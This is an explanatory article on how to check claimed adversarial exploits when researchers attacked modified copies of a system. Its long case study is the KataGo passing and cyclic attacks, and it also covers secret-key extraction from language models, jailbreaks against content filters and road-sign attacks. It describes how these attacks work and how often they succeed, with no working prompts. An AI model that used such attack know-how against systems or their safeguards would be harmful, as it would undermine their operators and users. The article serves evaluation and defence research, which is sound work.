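# Reproducing adversarial attack claims when the attackers have modified the victim's code

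## What a claimed exploit asserts, and which parts of a system an attacker can change

An adversarial attack is an input or series of actions designed to make an AI system fail. Examples include a sticker that stops a car's camera from recognising a stop sign, a message that gets a chatbot to disclose something confidential, and a sequence of moves that leads a strong Go program into a blunder. Researchers who find such an attack usually publish it as an exploit, which is a claim that a particular system fails in a particular way under attack. Other people then have to decide whether to believe the claim, because developers need to know whether there is a flaw to repair and users need to know whether they can still rely on the system.

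The decision is harder when the researchers ran the attack on their own altered copy of the system. Altering it is common and often sensible, but the alteration may have caused the copy's failure, in which case the failure is not evidence about the system everyone else uses.

### The parts of a claim

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave language models a secret key in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a user's messages) and told them to keep it confidential. They then sent messages meant to extract the key. An attack succeeded if the model's reply contained the key.

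The **victim** is the AI system that the attack targets, here the language model. The **harness** is the program that sends the messages and records the replies. The **scorer** is the rule that looks for the key in each reply; in other experiments it is a person or another model. The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts, or of targets, that the scorer counts as successes. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts on each victim, spread over 16 kinds of attack. A **fork** is a copy of the victim's source code that researchers have downloaded and changed, and the **unmodified release** is the version that the developer published. The **deployed system** is what customers use once a company has put the model into a product with its own settings, filters and surrounding software.

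A success rate needs a note on what it counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while published rates usually give the share of attack *goals* that the attacker met, sometimes after many tries at each. An attack with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

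The last term is the **threat model**, a statement of what the attacker can see and change, what resources they have, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible or trivial to refute. The same is true of a claimed attack. In the key game, an attacker who could edit the victim's code would make it print the key. So an attack that works only because the victim was edited counts as an exploit only if the threat model lets the attacker make that edit. Some threat models do, because anyone who downloads a model with public weights controls its code and settings, whereas a customer of a hosted chatbot controls neither.

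### The layers, from weights to scorer

A model's **weights** are the numbers it learns in training. Researchers short of computing power often compress them by storing each number with fewer bits. When Evertz and colleagues played the key game against CodeLlama 7b, a small code-writing model, attacks succeeded 18.21% of the time on an uncompressed copy and 69.52% of the time on a 2-bit copy from the same distributor, Ollama. Anyone who tested only the 2-bit copy would report a serious weakness that is mostly an effect of compression. Testing a compressed copy can also understate a weakness. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8b revealed the key in 10.04% of attempts, compared with 21.18% for the uncompressed model.

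The **inference code** is the software that runs the weights, including the code that formats the input and, in a Go-playing program, the search through possible moves. Suppose a fork of the key game's victim leaves out the formatting that separates the operator's instructions from the user's text. The model may then stop treating the order of confidentiality as an order and leak the key. A fork that truncates long inputs could instead delete the attack before the model reads it, which hides a real weakness. The effects of this layer can be hard to separate from those of the weights. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7b, one from Ollama and one from another distributor, TheBloke, gave success rates of 15.49% and 58.16%, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the compression and how much from the surrounding software. Faults in this layer also arise without tampering. InfoQ's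 *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes bugs that intermittently degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025, so the results of an attack tested in those weeks would have reflected the bugs as well as the model.

**Settings** are values that an operator can choose without touching the code, such as the randomness of a model's replies, the effort it spends on reasoning, or the number of positions a Go program examines before each move (its *visits*). Lowering them weakens the victim and may produce a false success, while raising them beyond what ordinary users can run may hide a weakness those users face. "Default settings" is also a poor description, because defaults can change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that on March 4, 2026, Anthropic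 lowered the default reasoning effort of its programming tool, Claude Code, from high to medium without changing the model's weights.

The **product** around the model consists of the system prompt, the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and tools such as a web browser. Leaving out the filters is the obvious way to get a false success here. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. One of them succeeded on 99% of requests against the model Mistral-7B by itself. Averaged over six filters, only 4% of its attempts got past both the input and output checks. They found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, and concluded that earlier work may have overestimated practical success. That is probably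 right as a general warning, but a real product runs its own filters, not all six, and another of the jailbreaks got past OpenAI's moderation filter 64% of the time. A stripped-down copy can also make a system look safer than it is, because an attack hidden in a web page, for example, cannot work on a test copy that has no browser.

An error in the **harness** can also change the result, even though the harness is not part of the victim. In the key game, a harness that accidentally pasted the key into the attacker's own message would record a success each time the model repeated it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes an error that instead made attacks fail. Sabre is a defence that processes images before a classifier sees them, and its creators had reported that the best attacks on a standard image set succeeded only 11% of the time. Such attacks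 follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels do the most damage. The evaluation code wrapped Sabre's processing step in a function that replaced the true gradient with a crude estimate, which sent the attacks in a poor direction. After Carlini changed that one line of code, the attacks succeeded every time.

A **scorer** that demands an exact match will miss a key that the model spells backwards, and a loose one may count any string of the right length. The problem is worse in jailbreak research, which has no exact key to look for. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that one scorer may reject a reply that another accepts. Some attacks also use a scorer to guide their search, and they can end up exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of the victim's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends using a separate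 scorer for the final count where possible.

### Why researchers alter the victim

Researchers can have legitimate reasons to alter a victim, so an alteration is not suspect in itself. If a released program keeps no record of its internal activity, anyone who wants to know why an attack works has to add code that logs it. Researchers who need thousands of attempts may have to make the victim run faster.

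Attack software often cannot connect to the victim unless the victim's code is changed. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) wanted to find bugs in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, with a tool that repeatedly varies a program's input and detects only crashes. Missing a face does not crash OpenCV, so they added a branch that deliberately crashed the program whenever it failed to find one. The tool then produced an image that was clearly still a face but that OpenCV did not recognise. The added crash signalled this failure to the tool but did not cause it, which anyone could check by giving the image to unmodified OpenCV.

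Carlini did something similar with a later version of Sabre. One line of that version rounded inputs to a few fixed levels, which made the gradient zero and left the attack no direction to follow. He disabled the line while searching for adversarial images but restored it for the final evaluation, so the defence's drop to 0% accuracy did not depend on the change.

Attackers may also alter the victim to block a known weakness so that they can find another. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with the Go program KataGo, then checked that their new attack also beat the program without the added defence. Later sections discuss that case and two general checks it suggests. A parity test compares the altered and original victims when no attack is under way, and a revert test repeats the attack with the alterations removed.

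### Four claims of rising strength

"We broke system X" can mean any of the following:

1. A component of X fails, for example its neural network without the search, or a fork.
2. The unmodified release of X fails.
3. The deployed system fails, with its real settings and everything around it.
4. A whole class of systems like X fails.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A component may fail in a way that the rest of the program would have caught. For example, a Go program uses search largely to correct its network's bad first guesses. The CodeLlama figures show that results can also differ between a compressed copy of a model and the original.

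Other people can add protections to a system between its release and its deployment. React2Shell, a critical flaw in the web-programming library React that became public in December 2025, is an example from ordinary software. Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that scanners were correctly detecting unpatched versions on sites that some hosting providers had already protected by other means. He thought many of the resulting reports to bug-bounty programmes might be false positives because the sites, as far as he knew, were not vulnerable even though the release they ran was.

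Road-sign attacks provide the best measurements of how much an attack's success rate can drop between an academic model and a commercial car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) first reproduced published attacks that hide a sign from a camera, using the academic models of the original papers. The reproductions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, where the papers had reported 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so poor reproduction is unlikely to explain the later results. The study then tested the attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, vehicle and model used to prepare the attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks tested on a different model from the one used to prepare them.

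One likely cause is outside the recognition model. Commercial systems tend to remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides the sign must succeed at every moment when the camera might detect it. But the two combinations that did work succeeded every time, although the original paper had reported a success rate under 20% for one of them. The laboratory results therefore overstated how well some attacks worked on deployed systems and understated others.

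Success against one of those cars did not generally carry over to the others, so the claim about a class needs its own evidence. Researchers often don't provide it. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 34 (47.2%) extended their findings at least in part to models they had not adequately tested.

A stronger claim also doesn't imply the weaker ones beneath it. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make its answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, this made the deployed product worse at programming, even though the model's weights had not changed. The company withdrew the instruction four days later.

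### Kinds of reproduction

A test of a claim can repeat the original work more or less closely. The closest thing to a standard vocabulary for this comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, which awards badges to papers whose results have held up. Ferro and Kelly, in *SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging*, list its three terms as repeatability, replicability and reproducibility. ACM swapped the definitions of two of them in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains.

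| Who does the work | With what code | ACM's term now | ACM's term before the 2020 swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team | Same code | Repeated | Repeated |
| New team | The authors' code | Reproduced | Replicated |
| New team | Code written independently | Replicated | Reproduced |

Many researchers use the words loosely or in the older sense, so a statement that someone "replicated" an attack means little unless the reader knows who ran which code.

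The distinction matters when a claim rests on an altered victim. A team that repeats its own experiment learns whether the result was luck. A new team using the authors' code can also discover that the result depended on the authors' machines or was misreported, but it inherits every change they made to the victim and every bug in their harness, so it may reproduce a false success. A reimplementation, in which the new team rewrites the attack from its description, avoids the inherited harness but doesn't by itself avoid the altered victim. ACM's terms don't specify which victim the new code must run against, so a team could rewrite the whole attack and still test it on the authors' altered copy.

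### Two ways to be wrong

If a verifier accepts a false exploit, developers look for a flaw that does not exist, users may leave a sound system, and later researchers may build on a false result. If the verifier dismisses a real exploit, the flaw remains open to anyone who finds it again.

Either error can lead to the other, as happened with React2Shell. Within hours of the announcement, people were circulating supposed exploits. Davidson explained that these worked only if a site's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. That would be unsafe with or without the flaw, so a demonstration on such a site proved nothing about React. Several publications and some vulnerability databases cited these demonstrations anyway. Davidson worried that an administrator who tried the bogus exploit on a properly configured site would see it fail and might conclude that the site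 was safe. The real flaw was as serious as announced. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that the security company confirmed a working public exploit on December 4, the day after the disclosure, and that the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on December 5.

Careful investigators can also dismiss valid complaints. In early March 2026, users began reporting real problems with Claude Code. Anthropic investigated, but the reports were hard to distinguish from normal feedback, and at first neither the company's own use of the tool nor its test suites reproduced the problems.

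## The Go dispute: an attack on KataGo run in a modified copy

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. At ordinary settings, it is stronger than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat it, using a modified copy they had made to train their attacks. The first attack made KataGo end the game too early. Go players argued over whether the program had really lost, and Wu could at first reproduce only part of the result. The second attack captured KataGo's stones, and people outside the research team reproduced it, some of them by hand.

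### How a game of Go ends

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player with nothing left to gain may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores points for the area they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

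By then the board usually holds some dead stones, which could not escape capture if play went on. Human players don't bother to capture them. They agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. If they disagree, they resume play.

Programs that play thousands of games against each other need rules a machine can apply without negotiation. They usually use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive. An empty region belongs to a player only if it touches that player's stones and no others. A single hopeless black stone can therefore prevent White from scoring any of the empty points around it, unless White captures the stone before the game ends.

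### The passing attack

KataGo chooses its moves in two stages. A neural network first looks at the position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then examines what might follow. At each of KataGo's turns in this search, it goes next to the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined after *c*, and P(c) is the network's probability for *c*. N is the number of positions examined so far from this point, n(c) is the number of those that follow *c*, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average estimate, while the second favours moves that have a high network probability but have hardly been explored.

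With no search, KataGo chooses its moves from its network's output alone. Wang and colleagues estimated that it plays like a weak professional at that setting, would rank among the world's top 500 players with 8 visits a move, and is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. In the fork, the researchers instead trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The news site Synced (2022) explained on November 2 that this rewards the adversary for exploiting its opponent rather than imitating it. The adversary also searches before it moves, and when the search reaches a position where it is KataGo's turn, it uses KataGo's own network to predict the reply. This is possible because the weights are public. Training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

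The resulting adversary plays Go badly. It secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. A human would say KataGo is winning easily. KataGo then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary's corner counts in full, but its scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo playing without search passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end, the network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86. When the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass early, the same adversary lost every game, which confirms that the early pass caused the defeats.

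### Whose rules?

Go players were unimpressed by the attack in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, a 2022 thread on the Online Go Server (OGS) forum. One wrote that the researchers had beaten the server or the ruleset, not KataGo. Another pointed out that every ruleset on OGS has a phase for removing dead stones, so the trick should not work there as long as the players agree correctly on which stones are dead. Several thought KataGo would be tiresome to play against if it captured every dead stone before passing.

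The critics were right that KataGo had won the published games under human rules, but Wang and colleagues had not claimed a win under those rules. They replied that KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to use and had trained under. KataGo trains under many rulesets, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. The program also has optional features that make it behave more like a human, including one that encourages it to pass when a game looks finished. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo with these features off.

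One critic made a sharper objection, that the researchers had tested KataGo under rules it had never trained on. The objection rested on a change to the Tromp-Taylor rules in KataGo's self-play, which spares a player from capturing dead stones inside "pass-alive" territory, meaning territory enclosed by groups that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. But the researchers had scored their games with the same change. It made no difference to the published examples, because the stones around KataGo's territory were not pass-alive. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, added in an online discussion that KataGo would not have won those games under any ruleset of this family that it had ever supported. The critic withdrew the objection after checking the definition.

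It is less clear how much KataGo had trained under these rules. Wang and colleagues say that modified Tromp-Taylor accounted for a larger share of the training data than any other ruleset. Wu privately estimated to them that the share was "a few %", or 10% or even 20% if one ignores small differences that should not matter here. KataGo had learned from about 57 million games, so even 2% would be over a million. Few of those games may have reached a position like the adversary's, though, because a program playing against itself gains nothing by scattering hopeless stones around the board.

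Human rules may also have influenced the network's play even with the human-friendly options turned off. It may have learned to pass early from the other rulesets in its training and continued to do so under this one. That would help explain the mistake, but passing early would still be a mistake under the rules in force.

KataGo stops making the losing pass when it searches more, which is the best evidence that it was not just playing by different rules. A longer search covers the pass and the opponent's pass in reply, which ends the game. The configured rules score that position as a loss, so KataGo plays on. If those rules had scored it as a win, more search would have confirmed the pass. With very few visits, the search may never reach the opponent's reply.

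This also left the critics with their most durable objection, that a bad suggestion from the network does little harm if the search immediately corrects it. One participant in the discussion with Wang accepted that the adversary had found a real error in the network but did not think it showed anything wrong with KataGo. Training the network to spot such positions might even make it weaker elsewhere. At this point Wang claimed only that the result was a genuine exploit of KataGo's policy network (the part that assigns probabilities to moves), and he agreed that more search removed the problem. Of the four claims set out earlier, both sides could accept the one that a component failed, but they disagreed about whether that counted as a defeat of KataGo.

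In the Life in 19x19 forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), Wu wrote on November 7, under the username lightvector, that the result was valid but that press coverage had left out two essential details. The result applied only under strict computer rules and, for the time being, only to KataGo with little or no search. He therefore thought it was of little practical interest to Go players, though he considered it legitimate research on the robustness of machine learning.

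That seems a fair summary of the passing attack, except that early passing had at least once been a real problem on a server for human players. A former OGS moderator recalled in the OGS thread that, a couple of years earlier, a cheat had found a way to make a bot pass too soon and had used it from several accounts. The moderator withheld the details and did not say which program the bot ran.

### A reproduction that partly failed

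Wu also tried the attack himself. The fullest description of his test is second-hand. It comes from someone who followed the Go programmers' chat server and copied some of Wu's words into the online discussion of the paper.

According to that account, Wu took positions where KataGo had passed in the published games and ran his own copy of the program on them. He saw the failure without search, and the adversary's positions did tend to raise the network's probability of passing. But even "a tiny amount" of search stopped KataGo from passing in those positions. This conflicted with the researchers' results, which included wins against a KataGo that searched.

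The same account lists three possible explanations:

1. The researchers had used an older version of KataGo than Wu, and its behaviour had changed in between.
2. Their changes to the code had broken something.
3. The part of KataGo that runs matches between copies of the program had a bug of its own, which the researchers had not introduced.

The writer's impression was that Wu found the third quite plausible.

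The strength of the claim depends on which explanation is correct. If the version was responsible, the exploit was real in that release but might not work in the next. If the fork was responsible, the wins against a searching KataGo were an artefact of the modified code. A bug in the match code would be a fault of the unmodified release, but it would affect few users, since most play against KataGo or analyse games with it and do not run matches between copies.

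No published source settles which explanation was right, but there is some reason to take each seriously. A version difference could matter because networks from different stages of KataGo's training have different weaknesses. The passing adversary won more than 99% of its games against the network it was trained to beat, but only around 22% against an older one. Wu's copy can't have been completely immune, however, because it still failed without search. As for the match code, Wang and colleagues state that they ran most of their evaluation games through KataGo's match command. A bug in that command would have affected most of their results with search and none of Wu's tests on single positions.

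KataGo's later *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the notes for release 1.12.4, does not help resolve the dispute. It describes two changes to how the search handles passing, one of which makes the search take more account of whether the rules require the capture of dead stones. That change resembles a repair of the disputed flaw, but according to the notes, the changes address an oddity discovered in recent versions only a week or two before the release. The notes do not mention the adversary.

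The final paper reports that Wu independently confirmed KataGo's weakness to the passing attack, but it does not give the number of visits he used. His confirmation therefore supports the claim that KataGo fails without search, which he had seen from the start, but it is unclear whether he ever reproduced a win against KataGo with search.

### How the claim about search changed

The researchers' figures moved closer to Wu's. In November 2022 they reported success against KataGo at 64 visits, which they described as near-superhuman strength. Early texts give different win rates. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an abstract by Wang, Gleave and colleagues for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives a rate above 80%, as does an abstract quoted by a user of the OGS forum. A second abstract with the same title gives more than 50%, as does Synced.

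The second version of the paper, which reached the Go forums on November 30, 2022, introduced the new attack and no longer needed the passing trick to make its case. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, after a Go forum had reported in February that another conference had rejected the paper. It gives much lower limits for the passing attack:

| Version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
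|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2022 | Passing | None (no search) | Over 99% |
| First, November 2022 | Passing | 64 | Over 50% or over 80%, depending on the text |
| Second, November 2022 | Cyclic | 2,048 | 77.6% |
| Final, 2023 | Passing | None (no search) | 99.9% (1,047 of 1,048 games) |
| Final, 2023 | Passing | 8 | 87.8% or 15.3%, depending on the adversary's search |
| Final, 2023 | Passing | 16 | 8% |
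| Final, 2023 | Passing | 32 or more | No successful exploitation |
| Final, 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% (1,000 games) |
| Final, 2023 | Cyclic | 1 million | 82% (50 games) |
| Final, 2023 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% (50 games) |

The two win rates at 8 visits come from two ways of predicting KataGo's replies. In the first, the adversary wrongly assumes that KataGo plays without search, and it wins 15.3% of the time. Giving the adversary more visits of its own did not help with this method. In the second, it runs a copy of KataGo's whole search every time it needs a prediction, and it wins 87.8% of the time. So "KataGo with 8 visits is vulnerable" holds mainly for an attacker who knows KataGo's settings and has the compute to simulate its search, rather than one who assumes that it doesn't search. Even so, *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang et al., 2023), the website that accompanies the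 paper, describes 8 visits as around the limit of what the passing adversary can exploit.

The researchers estimated that KataGo plays at the level of the best humans with 64 visits and somewhere in the top 500 with 8. The first and final versions of the paper may have tested differently trained adversaries, so the later figures do not prove that the earlier ones were wrong. They do mean that the claim about a near-superhuman opponent no longer rested on the passing attack. They also only partly agree with Wu's test, because he reported that even a tiny search stopped the pass, and 87.8% at 8 visits is a high rate.

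A separate comparison supports the critics who considered KataGo without search too easy a target. Wang and colleagues tried a crude program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. It won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, usually because of the points White gets for moving second. When KataGo searched with 4 visits, neither this program nor the other simple ones they tried worked well.

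### The cyclic attack

The researchers next trained an adversary against the patched KataGo, which could no longer lose by passing early. They trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo's network, then against stronger ones, and then gradually increased the strongest version's search to 131,072 visits a move. This took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, far more than the passing attack had taken.

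The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group. It surrounds the ring from outside while keeping some of its own stones inside, then gradually fills the liberties and captures the group. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but its network rates the group as safe. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

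The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It did just as well after the researchers removed the patch, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games.

The scoring objection does not apply here. A member of Life in 19x19 posted one of the games on December 18, 2022, and noted that KataGo's opponent had no dead stones at the end. KataGo had lost a huge group by ordinary capture, which counts under any rules. Another member thought a middling amateur would not have made such mistakes. In the OGS thread, where the first attack had been ridiculed, one contributor called the new version "a redemption story" and said the harsh words about the earlier one had been mostly deserved.

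More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still wins most games. It won 41 of 50 (82%) against a million visits a move and 36 of 50 (72%) against ten million, a difference small enough to be chance. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers split KataGo's search across 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken its play at a given number of visits. The results therefore show that KataGo can lose even with a very large search, but they may somewhat overstate how often. Wang and colleagues also had KataGo analyse positions from five of the million-visit games with a billion visits, and it still did not find the correct move.

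The search formula may explain the difference. The network gives an early pass a high probability, so the search examines it at once and soon reaches the reply that refutes it. In the cyclic positions, the network gives the right move a very low probability, P(c), so the search is slow to try it. Even after the search tries the move, the network may undervalue the positions that follow, which keeps V(c) low.

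Wu offered what he called an oversimplified explanation of the network's error. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may in effect start somewhere on the group and follow it in every direction, counting liberties until it reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and overestimate how many the group has. This shortcut works in well over 99% of ordinary positions, and self-play does little to train the network to use a better one. Wang and colleagues found some support for a specific fault with rings when they compared the network's internal activity on positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to the two positions, while the earlier layers did not.

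Wu had other grounds for believing the result. A couple of years earlier, he had tested two independently trained programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and both also had a lot of trouble with ring-shaped groups. He thought the new contribution was a program that could steer games into such positions automatically.

### Reproduction outside the fork

The wins at 4,096 visits came from games played in the researchers' own software, so those wins alone were open to the same doubts as the passing attack. Changes in the fork might have weakened KataGo, or the match code might have had a bug. Evidence from several other sources removed those doubts for the cyclic attack.

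Some early checks were informal. A member of Life in 19x19 called kvasir loaded one of the published games into another copy of KataGo, with different weights. This copy clearly identified KataGo's decisive mistake, but it needed about 300,000 more playouts (steps of the search, roughly equivalent to visits) before its score estimate showed the adversary winning. An OGS user reported a win, played by hand under Japanese rules, over a KataGo bot running 50 playouts a move. Two months later, a contributor to *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, mentioned a win by a 5-kyu player, an amateur of moderate strength. This was probably the same game. One reported win against such a shallow search is weak evidence of how often the method works, but it does show that someone could learn the attack from published games and carry it out under human rules, without running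 any of the researchers' code.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the paper's authors, provided the most important evidence. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine played its strategy by hand on KGS, a public Go server, against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers, and won 14 of 15 games. Pelrine won another game after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

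These games are better evidence against the objection about altered code than any further run of the adversary could be. The bot's operator had set it up, KGS supplied the playing conditions, and the attacker was a person playing without a computer's help, so a bug in the fork or the match command could not have affected the outcome. One limitation is that the attacker, Pelrine, belonged to the team, but according to the paper, other people have since used the same method to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

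The researchers also put the adversary itself on KGS for a month, so that anyone could play against it or watch it play other bots. Other people confirmed through these games that it could exploit the cyclic weakness and that human novices could beat it. *Human games*, part of the research organisation FAR AI's website about the attacks, records two games in which Tony Wang beat the adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points. FAR AI points out that the adversary was at a disadvantage because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, but expects that better predictions would not have changed the result. The adversary's wins therefore come from a specific weakness in its victims rather than from general skill.

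Wu confirmed the cyclic weakness as well, according to Wang and colleagues. His own posts are consistent with that, as is his next step of changing KataGo's training to repair the weakness.

The automatic attack transferred to other programs much less well than the human one. Without any retraining, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings the researchers believed to be superhuman. It was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Even a few wins are remarkable, because the best humans almost never beat these programs. The human wins show that several programs share the weakness, which the adversary's win rates alone would not establish. The adversary's particular way of reaching the ring failed to transfer.

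### A target that changed

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. Progress was gradual. In one example reported in the OGS thread, the probability of the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. Another contributor pointed out that the paper's main victim was a network from June 2022, before this training began.

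By the following spring, the original adversary no longer worked. It won none of 50 games against a network released on May 17, 2023, even though that network used only 32 visits a move. Someone who downloaded the current KataGo that month and ran the published attack would have seen it fail, and could have concluded that the original result was false.

The weakness remained, however. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, using roughly half the compute of its original training. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

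## Establishing which system was attacked and at what settings

In May 2023, whether an attack "beat KataGo" depended on the network, the adversary and the amount of search, so two careful testers could have reached opposite answers. The first step in checking an exploit is therefore to rewrite the claim as one sentence that a test could disprove.

### Writing the claim down

The sentence should name the victim and its version, the date, the attacker's access, the victim's settings, the attacker's budget and the rule for counting a success. Take the vague claim "KataGo can still be beaten". It is a fair short summary of a follow-up by several of the researchers behind the original attack, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* By then KataGo's developer had been training the program on cyclic positions for more than a year. A testable version of one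 of their results would be:

An adversary playing at 600 visits a move wins 56% of 19×19 games against KataGo's May 2024 network (kata1-b18c384nbt-s9996604416-d4316597426) playing at 65,536 visits a move. The adversary can query the victim's network but not read its weights, and it was trained with about 9% as much compute as the victim.

Anyone can download the network by that name and test the claim. A full statement would also give the ruleset, the number of games and the version of the code, which matters because the researchers again used their own fork. KataGo's developer began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month. Tseng and colleagues did not test them, because they would first have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into the fork, so their results did not show that the latest KataGo loses.

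For language models, the success rule also needs a comparison without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker as someone who sends a single text prompt and sees neither the weights nor the system prompt. The benchmark tested eight models with public weights on 264 hazardous requests, both stated plainly and disguised by published jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. The higher figure alone would overstate the attacks' effect, because the models gave some unsafe replies without them, so the benchmark reports the difference, 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

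### Identifying a model with public weights

When the victim's weights are public, a verifier can mostly establish which system was attacked by comparing files. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. If the attackers' weights and the developer's published weights have the same hash, they are the same weights. Version-control software gives each saved state of a program's code, called a commit, a similar identifier. For a fork, the verifier needs both the commit the attackers started from and the one they ran.

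Even if the hash of the weights matches, the model may have run at a different numerical precision, because some software compresses weights as it loads them. The hash also doesn't show how the software formatted the prompt. The safest record of the formatting is the exact text that reached the model.

Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute for these records, because two copies of a model can score almost the same and still differ a lot under attack. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with 8-bit copies of themselves. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored 62.76% and its 8-bit copy 62.30%. In the key-extraction experiment described earlier, an 8-bit copy of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B revealed the key only half as often as the original.

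Identical weights can produce different replies. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling in two models and sent the same 100 queries to hosted copies and to copies on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, which they attribute to small variations in how graphics processors calculate and to differences between the providers' software. A verifier who can't reproduce a reply word for word has therefore not shown that the attackers used a different model.

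### Identifying a hosted model

Someone who attacks a model through a company's service has no model file to hash, so the best available label is usually a dated version name. Many services also offer an undated name that points to whichever version is current, so two people who use it a month apart may reach different models. Even a dated name does not identify the filters and default settings around the model, which the company may change without notice.

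For models with public weights, the name also says little about how a given provider runs them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check this from the outside. They ask whether two batches of text could have come from the same model. In their main experiments the test works as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short fragments of Wikipedia.
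2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service, at the same randomness setting. Each reply is at most 50 tokens long, a token being a word or part of one.
3. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sources:

   D = (average match between two trusted replies) + (average match between two service replies) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

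5. Draw two fresh batches from the trusted copy and calculate D between them, 1,000 times over, to see how large a distance chance alone produces. If fewer than 5% of these distances are as large as the real one, conclude that the sources differ.

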